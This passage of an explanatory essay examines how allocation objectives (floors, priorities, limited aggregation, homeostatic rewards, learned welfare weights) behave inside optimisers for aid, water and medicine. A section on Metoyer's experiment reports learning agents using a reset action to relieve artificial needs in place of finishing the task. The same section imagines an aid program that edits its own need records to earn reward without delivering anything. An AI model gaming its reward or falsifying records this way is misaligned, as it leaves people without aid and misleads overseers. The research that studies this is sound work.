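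Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result. If a single Markovian reward can rank a program's possible policies in the same order as an objective with several goals, then some weighted sum of those goals can too. Usually no Markovian reward can match a worst-off-first objective. The exception is when the same household is worst off under every policy, because then only its water counts. A lexicographic objective can be matched only if the lower goals add nothing, which happens when they rank the policies exactly as the top goal does, in exactly the reverse order, or all as equal.

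Putting the worst-off first and strict priority fail for different reasons. An ordinary objective function can put the worst-off first by using the smaller of two households' averages, but nobody can split that number into separate daily rewards. Strict priority generally can't be expressed as a single number, because a program can mix its policies in any proportion and Debreu's argument then applies.

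Skalse and Abate assume that the designer can't change what the program knows about its situation. If the designer could, they might add a running total of each household's deliveries and give a reward at the end of the week equal to the smaller of the two totals. This objective is slightly different and arguably better. If the program made only one delivery a week, tossing a coin would give both households the same average, but each week one of them would end up with nothing.

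The standard is also demanding, since the reward has to rank every policy correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, there is always a Markovian reward that achieves this, provided the policy involves no chance or memory. Skalse and Abate defend the higher standard by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones.

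They compare their theorem to one that Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that each person and the group maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for a good may be fairer than giving it to one person outright, a difference that no weighted sum can reflect.

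*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a direct reply to Silver and his co-authors. It points out that linear weights can never select certain compromises. Suppose the program could split each ten-litre delivery, but spilled two litres and left each household with four. With weights that add up to one, the split scores four, while delivering everything to the household with the larger weight scores at least five, so the program would never select the split, even if everyone involved would choose it.

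Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument. If a program keeps its goals separate, people can see what it gave up for what, and it can refer a decision to them when it's unclear which trade-off they want. Their example is a parrot flying into an automated factory whose software has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. For people content with fixed rates of exchange, this argument seems stronger than the mathematical one, because mathematically they lose nothing by using a single reward. Those who want strict priorities can use purpose-built algorithms, such as those in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022).

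Shakerinava and colleagues provide axioms for strict priorities in a sequence of decisions. They drop continuity and add memorylessness, meaning that past events don't affect a person's preferences about what happens next. The program then receives a list of rewards at each step and compares the totals lexicographically. With suitable discounting, at least one deterministic policy is best from every starting point. If the program instead maximises one goal subject to a limit on another, it may have to act at random, and its best policy may depend on where it starts, because such limits violate independence as well as continuity.

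Memorylessness is a questionable assumption for necessities. If household A received yesterday's water, that seems a good reason to give today's to B.

### Needs that resist ranking

Completeness is also controversial. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, many philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

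Suppose an agency can build either a clinic for 1,000 patients or 40 homes, and its staff think neither plan is better. If adding a forty-first home would not make the housing plan better than the clinic, the original plans were not equally good. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* explains that numbers then cannot represent even the order of the two plans, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

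Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If one small step can't make two artists incomparable, Michelangelo must be comparable to Mozart as well. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that her argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, and depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

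John Broome and others attribute the whole phenomenon to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and then it is neither true nor false that the clinic is better. Broome argued that this vagueness rules out incommensurability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on. It is also possible that one plan is better but nobody knows which.

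If the problem is ignorance, the agency should find out more about the patients and the families. If it is vagueness or parity, more data won't help, but the program can use the range of exchange rates that the staff would accept, for example anything between 20 and 40 clinic patients per home.

| Alternative to a clinic for 1,000 | Worth in clinic patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 homes | 400 to 800 | Clinic is better |
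| 40 homes | 800 to 1,600 | Undecided |
| 41 homes | 820 to 1,640 | Undecided |
| 60 homes | 1,200 to 2,400 | Homes are better |

The range reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument and still rules out some plans. The staff may disagree about its endpoints, and a rate of 19 is hardly more absurd than a rate of 20.

### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. The clinic and the 40 homes meet only the second standard, because neither plan can be ranked against the other. A program could therefore pick either, or ask somebody to choose.

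The looser standard can lead to a loss. Suppose the program has planned the clinic for 1,000 patients and switches to the 40 homes, which are not worse. If it can then replace the homes with a clinic for 950 patients, which is not worse than the homes either, it may switch again and end up with a smaller clinic than it first planned. If it pays $10,000 to restore the original plan, it is back where it started with less money. A program that reconsiders its plans every hour could repeat this until it had spent its budget.

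Broome answers that anyone who chose the homes over the larger clinic has already rejected the smaller one. They may change their mind, but only by disowning the earlier decision. A designer could add a similar rule by having the program record the options it rejects and refuse anything worse than one of them. Chang thinks that people who commit to one of two options on a par create a new reason to stick with it.

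A simpler remedy is to choose one rate from the range and keep it. At 30 patients per home, the homes are worth 1,200 patients and the program never switches to a clinic for 950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires complete preferences, though most decision theorists think it should be possible to complete them without violating transitivity. A fixed rate completes them in this way, but it hides how open the choice was, so the agency should publish that a rate of 22 would have favoured the clinic.

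Incomplete rankings also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two contractors make offers that depend on a permit, which the city is equally likely to grant or refuse.

| | Permit granted | Permit refused |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor | Clinic for 1,010 | 41 homes |
| Second contractor | 40 homes | Clinic for 1,000 |

If the program compares the offers separately under each possible permit decision, neither offer wins. But the first contractor offers the same chances of a clinic or homes as the other, with a slightly better version of each. Caspar Hare, who invented this kind of case, argues that one should take the improved offer. The program reaches the same answer using the range of rates if it averages each offer's possible outcomes before comparing the offers, because the first contractor then wins at every rate.

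### Many small benefits against one grave need

Exchange rates raise another problem when the benefits go to different people. In the milder view of comfort, one person's comfort could never add up to more than one unit, while a death counted as a loss of 10,000 units, so the comfort of 10,001 people could outweigh a death. A program that maximises total well-being, or quality-adjusted life years, will let someone die if doing so cures enough headaches. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, calls this choice "Life for Headaches" and thinks we should save the life however many headaches there are.

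Never adding up benefits would be just as hard to accept. According to Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Limited aggregation is the view that both judgements are right.

*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's version, Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. The planner then satisfies whichever group of these claims has the greatest total strength.

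Suppose preventing a death has a strength of 100, preventing paralysis 50 and saving a hand 20, and that a claim counts only if it is at least 40 per cent as strong as its strongest competitor. A hospital can prevent one death, three cases of paralysis (150 in total) or the loss of eight hands (160 in total). It should prevent the paralysis rather than the death, and save the hands rather than prevent the paralysis, because the totals are higher. But it should prevent the death rather than save the hands, because saving a hand is too weak a claim to count against preventing a death. No objective function can represent these circular preferences, because it would have to give each option a higher score than itself.

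If all three options are available, the hands don't count and the hospital prevents the paralysis. If the dying patient moves to another hospital, the hands count again and the hospital saves the hands instead, although nothing about the remaining patients has changed.

A *Summary* of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* explains a distinction she draws between two views, which may help. One can deny that many small harms ever add up to something worse than a death, or accept that they do but deny that our duties follow the total. Circularity is less troubling for the second view, because our duties may reasonably depend on which options are available. But a designer who adopts that view needs a rule for choosing as well as an objective function that ranks outcomes.

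Combining decisions can also reverse them. Suppose two wards each have to choose which patients to treat.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North ward | 1 death (100) | 3 paralyses (150) | Option 2 |
| South ward | 2 paralyses (100) | 6 lost hands (120) | Option 2 |
| Both wards together | 1 death and 2 paralyses (200) | 3 paralyses and 6 lost hands (150, as hands don't count) | Option 1 |

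The philosopher Joe Horton considers such reversals one half of a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. The other half is that a losing group of patients can overtake a winning one even though the winning group gains more and stronger claims. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart agrees that this second result would be devastating but thinks a well-designed version of limited aggregation can avoid it. Hart concedes that no version can avoid the reversals but does not consider them fatal. They are still awkward for a program, because its results would depend on whether the hospital ran it once for each ward or once for the whole building.

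Risk makes the problem worse. Suppose a medicine would cure the migraines of ten million people but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each of them might sensibly take it, just as they might cross a street to pick up a £5 note. Yet about ten of them would die, and limited aggregation seems to rule out sacrificing ten lives to cure any number of migraines. A planner would therefore approve the medicine if they considered each person's prospects, but reject it if they considered what will eventually happen to people. Steuwer argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that attempts to base limited aggregation on eventual outcomes face their own dilemma.

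Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses cases with risk and several decisions to argue that limited aggregation has unacceptable results. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) shows that the same argument works without risk, and traces the conflict to principles about how choices should fit together over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about parity. This defence is reasonable for a person who makes a few such choices in a lifetime, but a program may make thousands a day. Its designers would have to decide whether to count an hour's deliveries or a year's deliveries as one decision.

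A program that serves a known population can avoid most of this by giving death a large but finite weight. Suppose it counts a headache as one unit and a death as a million, in a district of 100,000 people. Even if everyone had a headache, curing them all would not outweigh saving one life. A one-in-ten-million risk of death would count as only a tenth of a unit, so the program could still hand out painkillers. Its choices would not form cycles or depend on how anyone grouped the decisions. The designers would have to accept that, in a country of 60 million, enough headaches could outweigh a life.

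## How do floors, priorities and satiation behave inside an optimiser?

Two programs can put the same weights on two needs and still divide a supply very differently, because the result also depends on how the objective function combines them. Suppose a relief agency has a truck with room for 12 units of water and medicine. Its designers have decided that a unit of medicine is worth 1.2 times as much as a unit of water. If w is the amount of water and m the amount of medicine, the simplest objective is

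**score = w + 1.2m**

A unit of medicine always scores more than a unit of water, so the truck carries 12 units of medicine and no water. If the weight on medicine were 0.99 instead of 1.2, the truck would carry only water. A small error in a weight can therefore change the whole delivery.

A sum of logarithms behaves much better:

**score = ln(w) + 1.2·ln(m)**

Each further unit now adds less than the one before, which mathematicians call concavity. Another unit of water adds about 1 ÷ w, and another unit of medicine about 1.2 ÷ m. The best load makes these equal, with about 5.5 units of water and 6.5 of medicine. Changing the weight on medicine from 1.2 to 0.99 shifts only about half a unit from medicine to water.

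### What a floor costs

The logarithms guarantee some water but not enough. If people need 8 units, the designers can add a floor, a rule that w must be at least 8. The truck then carries 8 units of water and 4 of medicine.

At that point, more medicine would raise the score at a rate of 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.3 per unit, and more water at a rate of 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. Lowering the floor slightly would let the truck carry more medicine in place of water, so the floor's shadow price is 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175. This rate holds only for small changes. Lowering the floor by a whole unit, to 7, would add 0.134 to the score, because extra medicine adds less as the truck carries more of it.

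Inside the optimiser, a floor has the same effect as a higher weight, although people often think it exempts a necessity from trade-offs. With no floor and a weight of 2.4 on water, the truck would carry the same 8 and 4 as it does with the floor. The equivalent weight depends on how much room the truck has.

| Room on the truck | Water and medicine | Shadow price of the floor | Weight on water that gives the same load |
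|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 9.1 and 10.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 units | 8 and 4 | 0.175 | 2.4 |
| 9 units | 8 and 1 | 1.075 | 9.6 |
| 8.1 units | 8 and 0.1 | 11.875 | 96 |

Designers who chose the floor when they had a 20-unit truck gave up nothing for it, but on the smallest truck the same floor leaves almost no room for medicine. That trade-off may be right if people will die without the eighth unit of water, but people also die without medicine. A program that reports the floor's shadow price with each plan would at least alert staff when meeting the floor means giving up a lot of other benefit.

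Some designers use a softer floor, which subtracts a penalty from the score for each unit below the floor. On the 12-unit truck, a penalty of 0.1 per unit is too small, and the water falls to about 7. A penalty of 0.2 keeps it at 8 because it exceeds the shadow price. But on the 9-unit truck the shadow price is 1.075, and with the same penalty the water falls to 5.8. A fixed penalty that protects a necessity in ordinary times can therefore fail in a shortage.

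### When the floors do not fit

Suppose the designers also set a floor of 6 units for medicine. The two floors add up to 14 units, so the 12-unit truck can't carry enough to meet both. An ordinary solver will report that the problem has no solution, and the driver still won't know what to load. The designers need a rule for this case, and several are reasonable.

| Rule | Water | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
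| Meet the water floor first | 8 | 4 |
| Meet the medicine floor first | 6 | 6 |
| Cut both floors by the same percentage | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Minimise the sum of the squared shortfalls | 7 | 5 |
| Minimise the total shortfall, counting medicine 1.2 times | 6 | 6 |

The right choice depends on what happens below each floor. If taking most of a course of antibiotics does no good, cutting both floors by the same percentage may waste all the medicine. Similarly, if 1,000 litres of water could keep 66 people alive but not 100, dividing it equally among 100 may save no one.

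A program could instead maximise the number of people who reach their floor, but this would favour those already close to it. With 30 litres to give out and a floor of 15, it would bring six people up from 10 litres before it helped two people who had none. Minimising the total shortfall in litres would treat the two groups equally, and minimising the sum of squared shortfalls would favour the two people with none.

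### From the sum to the worst-off

The plain sum and the sum of logarithms both belong to a family of formulas called power means:

**score = (a·w^q + b·m^q)^(1/q)**

The weights a and b add up to one, and b is still 1.2 times a. When q is 1, the formula is a weighted average, which ranks loads in the same order as the plain sum. As q approaches zero, it ranks them in the same order as the sum of logarithms. As q falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the smaller of the two amounts.

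| q | Water | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Minus infinity | 6 | 6 |

If w and m stand for two people's well-being instead of two goods, lowering q gives more priority to whoever has less, much as raising η did for people with lower incomes. As q falls, the formula moves from maximising total well-being towards putting the worst-off first.

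A program can use these formulas even when it doesn't know in advance how much each person will benefit. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, consider an agency that repeatedly hands out a few identical units, such as visits from a health worker, to a fixed group of people. Nobody gets more than one unit in a round. The program sets each person's chance of getting one, and counts their utility as that chance multiplied by their average benefit. Their algorithm works in four steps:

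1. Give everyone a unit once and record how much each person benefits.
2. Calculate a range that probably contains each person's average benefit.
3. Assume that everyone's benefit is at the top of their range, and find the chances that give the highest score.
4. Draw recipients according to those chances, record their benefits, update the ranges and go back to step 3.

Under the plain sum, the optimism in step 3 makes the program keep trying people it knows little about, because their ranges are wide. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the total loss, compared with always using the best fixed chances, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds therefore about doubles the total loss and halves the average loss per round. The proof also covers two other families of formulas, named after Kolm and Gini, that range from the sum to worst-off-first in different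 ways. In the Gini family, a person's weight depends only on their rank by utility, and the person with the lowest utility gets the largest weight.

Worst-off-first can give most of a resource to the person who gains least from it. Suppose there is one unit per round for two people, who gain 3 and 1 from it. Maximising the sum always gives it to the person who gains 3. With q at zero, each person gets it half the time. Worst-off-first gives it to the person who gains 1 three quarters of the time, so that both average 0.75 a round. The total gain is then 1.5 a round, compared with 3 when maximising the sum.

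This happens because the algorithm gives everyone who receives nothing a utility of zero, as if they all started equally badly off, when the person who gains little may already be comfortable. An agency that wants to help the worst-off would have to add a measure of each person's situation before the visit. Pardeshi and colleagues also assume that average benefits stay the same over time. That is reasonable for a long tutoring programme but not for water, because a household that received some yesterday gains less from it today.

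### Holding back stock

That algorithm allocates every unit in the round it arrives, but many agencies have to make a stock last. Suppose a relief centre has 300 litres of water for two days. Ten people are there today, and either 5 or 20 others will arrive tomorrow, with equal probability.

If the program maximises the expected sum of the logarithms of each person's share, it divides the stock in proportion to the expected number of people, 10 today and 12.5 tomorrow. Today's group gets 133 litres, or 13.3 each. The remaining 167 litres provide 33 each if 5 people need water tomorrow, but only 8.3 each if 20 do.

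If everyone must have at least 10 litres whatever happens, the program has to keep 200 litres for tomorrow. Today's people then get 10 litres each, a quarter less than before. If only 5 people arrive tomorrow, they get 40 litres each, and today's cut was unnecessary. A designer could require the floor to hold only with a certain probability, but would then have to decide how often it may be missed.

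An indivisible stock, such as a single dose of antivenom, must be either used now or saved for later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses a similar choice for caseworkers who can make only a limited number of exceptions to an official rule. With two periods and one exception left, the best policy is to use the exception now only if the gain is at least as large as the expected gain from having it in the final period, and the same comparison applies to the dose.

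Suppose one patient arrives each day at each of two clinics, and the dose would add six years of life on average. At one clinic, half the patients would gain five years and half would gain seven. At the other, nine in ten would gain two years and one in ten would gain 42. On the first of two days, the threshold at both clinics is six years, so the clinic with similar patients uses the dose that day half the time, and the clinic with more varied patients uses it one time in ten.

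| | Similar patients | Very different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if the first patient always gets the dose | 6 years | 6 years |
| Expected gain under the threshold rule | 6.5 years | 9.6 years |

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, multiplying every gain by the same number does not change how often the best policy uses an exception. That frequency depends on the shape of the distribution, especially how often very large gains occur. A planner who knows only the average benefit of a dose therefore can't tell how much waiting is worth.

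The rule depends on a good forecast and on stock that does not spoil quickly. It also means staff will sometimes turn away a patient while a dose is still in the refrigerator. Many would find that very hard, particularly if the patient might die and nobody can be sure who will come tomorrow.

### Needs that can be full

If the objective is a sum of logarithms, another litre of water always raises the score a little, even when the household's cistern is already full. A homeostatic objective instead rewards keeping a quantity near a target or within a range, as the body does with temperature. Researchers have used such objectives as rewards in reinforcement learning.

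In Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, an agent has four needs, each with a target level. Its drive, a measure of how far it is from the targets, is

**drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)**

where each d is the distance of one need from its target. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of water, 1 unit short of food, and at its target for everything else. A unit of water lowers the drive from 9.06 to 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. A unit of food lowers it only to 9, for a reward of about 0.06. The agent therefore has a strong reason to deal with the larger shortage, though not an absolute one.

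With targets of 8 units of water and 3 of medicine, a homeostatic objective would leave the truck's twelfth space free for something else. But this formula penalises being 3 units above a target as much as being 3 units below it. That makes sense for insulin but not for a household's water, because a program would get a higher score by draining a full cistern. For most necessities it would be better to count only shortfalls, or to penalise a surplus only once it does harm.

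Dulberg and colleagues compared an agent that learned from this single combined reward with one that had a separate learning program for each of its four needs. Each program estimated how good every move would be for its own need, and the agent chose the move with the highest total. In a small simulated world, the agent with separate programs reached its targets sooner and needed almost no deliberate random exploration. It also kept its other needs near their targets when the researchers fixed one need at a level it had never experienced. The same change badly disrupted the agent with the combined reward. The design with separate programs still puts the needs on one scale, because the agent adds the four estimates together.

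Some researchers hope that bounded objectives will also be safer, because an agent gains nothing by pursuing a need beyond its target. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö's *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2025) proposes tests for AI systems in simple grid worlds, some with more than one agent. The tests emphasise homeostatic and bounded objectives. Rewarding excess is a real weakness of ordinary objectives, but an objective that avoids it may still fail in other ways.

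### Relieving the need without doing the task

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting the reward prevents a learning agent from exploiting it. The agents played two small computer games, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door, then reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. Finishing either game earns a reward of up to 1, which is higher for faster finishes.

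The agents also had three artificial needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. When the drive fell, the agents earned a reward equal to the fall, and when it rose, they lost reward equal to the rise. Over a whole game, these gains and losses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it relieved them.

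Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The table shows how many training runs produced an agent that reliably finished the game.

| | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

This outcome did not earn the highest reward. On each of 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked afterwards, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and finishing the game. The DoorKey agents that had the reset earned only about 0.7. They failed to learn a good plan that had the highest score, whereas with litres of water, a program can fail because a bad plan has the highest score.

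The agents' choices stayed close to random, and in half of the DoorKey settings they used the reset less often than chance, so it would be misleading to call them addicted to it. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already used the reset often enough to earn most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for finishing. The experiments did not test this explanation.

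The artificial needs were very useful unless the agents could reset them. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded when the only reward was for finishing. All 20 succeeded when the needs were added, but only 1 did when the agents could also reset them.

Penalising each reset by 0.1 solved the problem. All 20 runs succeeded, where Metoyer had predicted 3. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. The penalised agents still learned more slowly than agents without a reset, so removing the reset would be better where possible.

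The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses registered in advance, including this one. Metoyer had also expected growing needs to speed up learning, but they did not. Another failed prediction concerned agents that repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to relieve the same need. In DoorKey, this happened in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew quickly and in none when they grew slowly. In KeyCorridor, it appeared early in training, but by the end only one of 80 runs still showed it, and that agent finished the game anyway.

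The evidence comes from two simple games and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout, so it can't show how common the problem is. But an aid program could have a loophole like the reset. If it earned a reward whenever a household's recorded need fell, and could edit the records itself, it could earn the reward without delivering anything. Having staff confirm each delivery would make such edits harder, and preventing the program from editing the records would be safer still.

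### Priority when there is very little to give

Many public agencies rank people by need and serve them in order until the money runs out, rather than scoring combined well-being. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this strict ranking with weighted shares, which reserve part of the supply for each category of people.

Giving families priority for housing and reserving a share of homes for them differ in whose chances fall when more families apply. Suppose 40 families and 60 single adults apply for 50 homes. If families come first, all 40 get a home and 10 single adults do too, so a single adult has a 17 per cent chance. If five more families apply, that chance falls to 8 per cent, while every family still gets a home. If the agency instead reserves 70 per cent of the homes for families, 35 go to families and 15 to single adults. Five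 more families would then lower each family's chance from 88 to 78 per cent but leave a single adult's at 25 per cent.

Moon and Guha applied both rules to data on people in shelters in a large North American city in October 2024. Neither rule used refugee status, but the refugees were more likely to be in families. When there were homes for only 5 per cent of the people, strict priority for families gave homes to 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of others, so refugees were about 26 per cent more likely to get one. With 70 per cent of the homes reserved for families, the difference was 13 per cent.

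A gap of one percentage point may look small to an official, while someone in the shelter notices that another group has a much better chance of getting a home. The relative gap could be far larger in other populations, for instance if one group had hardly any members in the top category. This is a good reason to report both the absolute and the relative gap. A large relative gap does not show that strict priority is wrong, because the model measures who gets a home, not how much harm people suffer without one. If families need homes more urgently, weighted shares narrow the gap by leaving some of those families in shelters.

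Either rule can also conflict with a caseworker's judgement that someone lower on the list would benefit more. Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homeless services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose, without algorithmic recommendations, between emergency shelters and transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They trained a simple model to predict the usual choice for each household and counted any other choice as discretion.

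Among households that the model predicted would get transitional housing, each departure from transitional housing in the previous week was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds that caseworkers would send the household to a shelter instead. The odds of any exception were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing a limited number of exceptions, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that weekend staffing or a different mix of cases on Mondays could explain the Monday increase. The data don't show whether the exceptions helped anyone.

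The theory still suggests a problem with a fixed monthly allowance of exceptions. A caseworker with one exception left should save it for a very large gain if it is early in the month, but use it for any gain on the last day. Two identical households could therefore be treated differently because they applied on different dates.

### High priority, but no plan

A program can also rank people by need and then serve them in a very different order. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system that scores households on seven moral criteria and then plans how to spend an aid budget. It considers up to 81 plans for each household, which differ in how much of the need they cover, how long they last, how often they pay, and whether they provide cash, vouchers or food. The system estimates how much each plan would reduce the household's need and funds the plans with the largest reduction per dollar.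 A person then reviews the queue, and the system may not reject anyone on its own.

In a demonstration with 400,000 households and a budget of $12 million, the planner assigned plans to 109,650 households. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, only 384 received one.

Software generated the households, the moral judgements from which the system learned its weights, and the effects of aid. Nowak has not trained the system on any real data, so the result does not show how often needy families go without aid in practice. It does show that this objective can leave them without it. A poor search is unlikely to be the explanation, because in a separate test on 12,000 synthetic households, the planner scored 99.4 per cent as high as one that knew exactly how the simulated world worked.

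The 616 households that got nothing were slightly needier than the 384 that got a plan, but they were more expensive to help. Their basic needs typically cost $163 a month, compared with $105 for the households that got a plan. Larger households cost more, yet the planner gives the same score for closing the same relative gap whether a household has two people or eight. Eight adults need about 3.2 times as much money as two, according to Nowak's formula. If the planner multiplied each score by the number of people, the larger household would score four times as much for 3.2 times the cost, and so would score more per dollar.

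Counting people would not solve the whole problem, as three of the households show.

| Moral rank | Share of basic needs unmet | Monthly cost of basic needs | Cost of plan | Score | Score per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | $78.50 | $125 | 0.343 | 0.274 |
| 281 | 97% | $271.97 | No plan | – | – |
| 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | $40 | 0.370 | 0.922 |

The household ranked 221,544th was nearly able to meet its own needs, so a small payment closed its gap. The planner adds up reductions in need without giving extra weight to the neediest households, much as the plain sum for the truck did not account for how little water was on board. A concave objective would give more credit for helping a household that is missing almost everything.

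Alternatively, the agency could set a floor and help the 1,000 highest-ranked households before anyone else. Judging from the typical figures, closing the whole gap for the other 616 for three months would cost about $300,000, or 2.5 per cent of the budget. At the average cost of a plan, that money would otherwise help about 2,700 households with less serious needs.

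## Who should set the weights, and can a machine learn them?

Nowak's aid planner learned its moral weights from software-generated judgements, and a real agency would need a better source. The agency could infer the weights from its past decisions, survey people about who should come first, or ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. All three methods readily produce weights, but it is harder to tell whether those weights reflect anyone's values.

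### Weights implied by past decisions

A programme may put a household first because that household would gain more than others, or because the programme gives its gains more weight. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight separate these explanations by estimating the gains. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families to send their children to school and to clinics. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could compare similar households with and without the payments and estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, schooling and health.

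Björkegren and his co-authors then looked for the weights that best explained the programme's order of priority. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the programme ranked households by

**priority = welfare weight × estimated gain**

Suppose the last indigenous household admitted to a programme would gain 150 pesos a month, and the last non-indigenous household would gain 100. Both are at the cut-off, so their priorities (weight times gain) are equal, and the indigenous household's weight must be two thirds of the other's. This can happen even if the programme admits 70 per cent of indigenous households and only 40 per cent of the others, because a larger share of indigenous households may have large gains.

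The PROGRESA data showed this pattern. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but they also benefited more, and the ranking implied a lower welfare weight for them. Someone who looked only at enrolment would have inferred a higher weight.

Officials selected households with a poverty score before anyone had measured what the payments would achieve. The calculation treats the ranking as if they had known the gains, so the low weight may reflect their lack of information rather than their values.

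The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost shows how misleading this could be. At the enrolment threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. If the programme's benefit were proportional to that number, the method would infer that the hospital valued the same gain only 0.79 times as much for a Black patient as for a White patient. But the gap came from a badly chosen proxy, and nothing suggests that the hospital meant to apply such a weight. A program that learned its values from the hospital's choices would treat the mistake as a value to follow in later decisions.

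Politics can distort the weights too. If a government enrols families in marginal constituencies first, the method will overstate how much the government values their welfare. If the government avoids remote villages because deliveries there are expensive, the villagers will appear to have low weights unless the analyst accounts for the cost. Errors in the estimated gains also distort the weights. If the estimate for one group is double the true gain, that group's weight will look half as large as it should.

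More data would not remove the ambiguity, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour cannot reveal what someone wants without some assumption about how they make mistakes. Implied weights are more useful for auditing decisions. Officials who learn that their ranking discounts indigenous families' gains by a third can defend the discount or change the ranking.

### Asking people who should come first

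In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The matching software usually finds many sets of swaps that produce the same number of transplants, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. The researchers turned the answers into a score for each type of patient and used the scores to break ties in simulated exchanges.

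They calculated the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

**chance of choosing A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)**

If people choose A over B three times out of four, A's score is three times B's. This ratio measures how often people choose A, not how much more they think A's life matters. Those who chose A might favour A only slightly. Such scores are reasonable for breaking ties, but a program that added them up would save one A rather than two Bs, a choice that nobody in the survey was asked about.

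People also change their answers. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks (*On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found a lower rate, 6.9 per cent, for repeated questions in similar data (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). Either rate is low enough for a rough ranking of patients, but the changes are concentrated in the close cases, where guidance is most needed.

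Some people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues let participants express indecision between two patients and built models to explain when they did so. A survey that forces a choice turns this indecision into noise. It also hides people who have decided that both patients deserve an equal chance.

### A food charity that let its stakeholders vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues worked with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design an algorithm that suggests where each donation should go.

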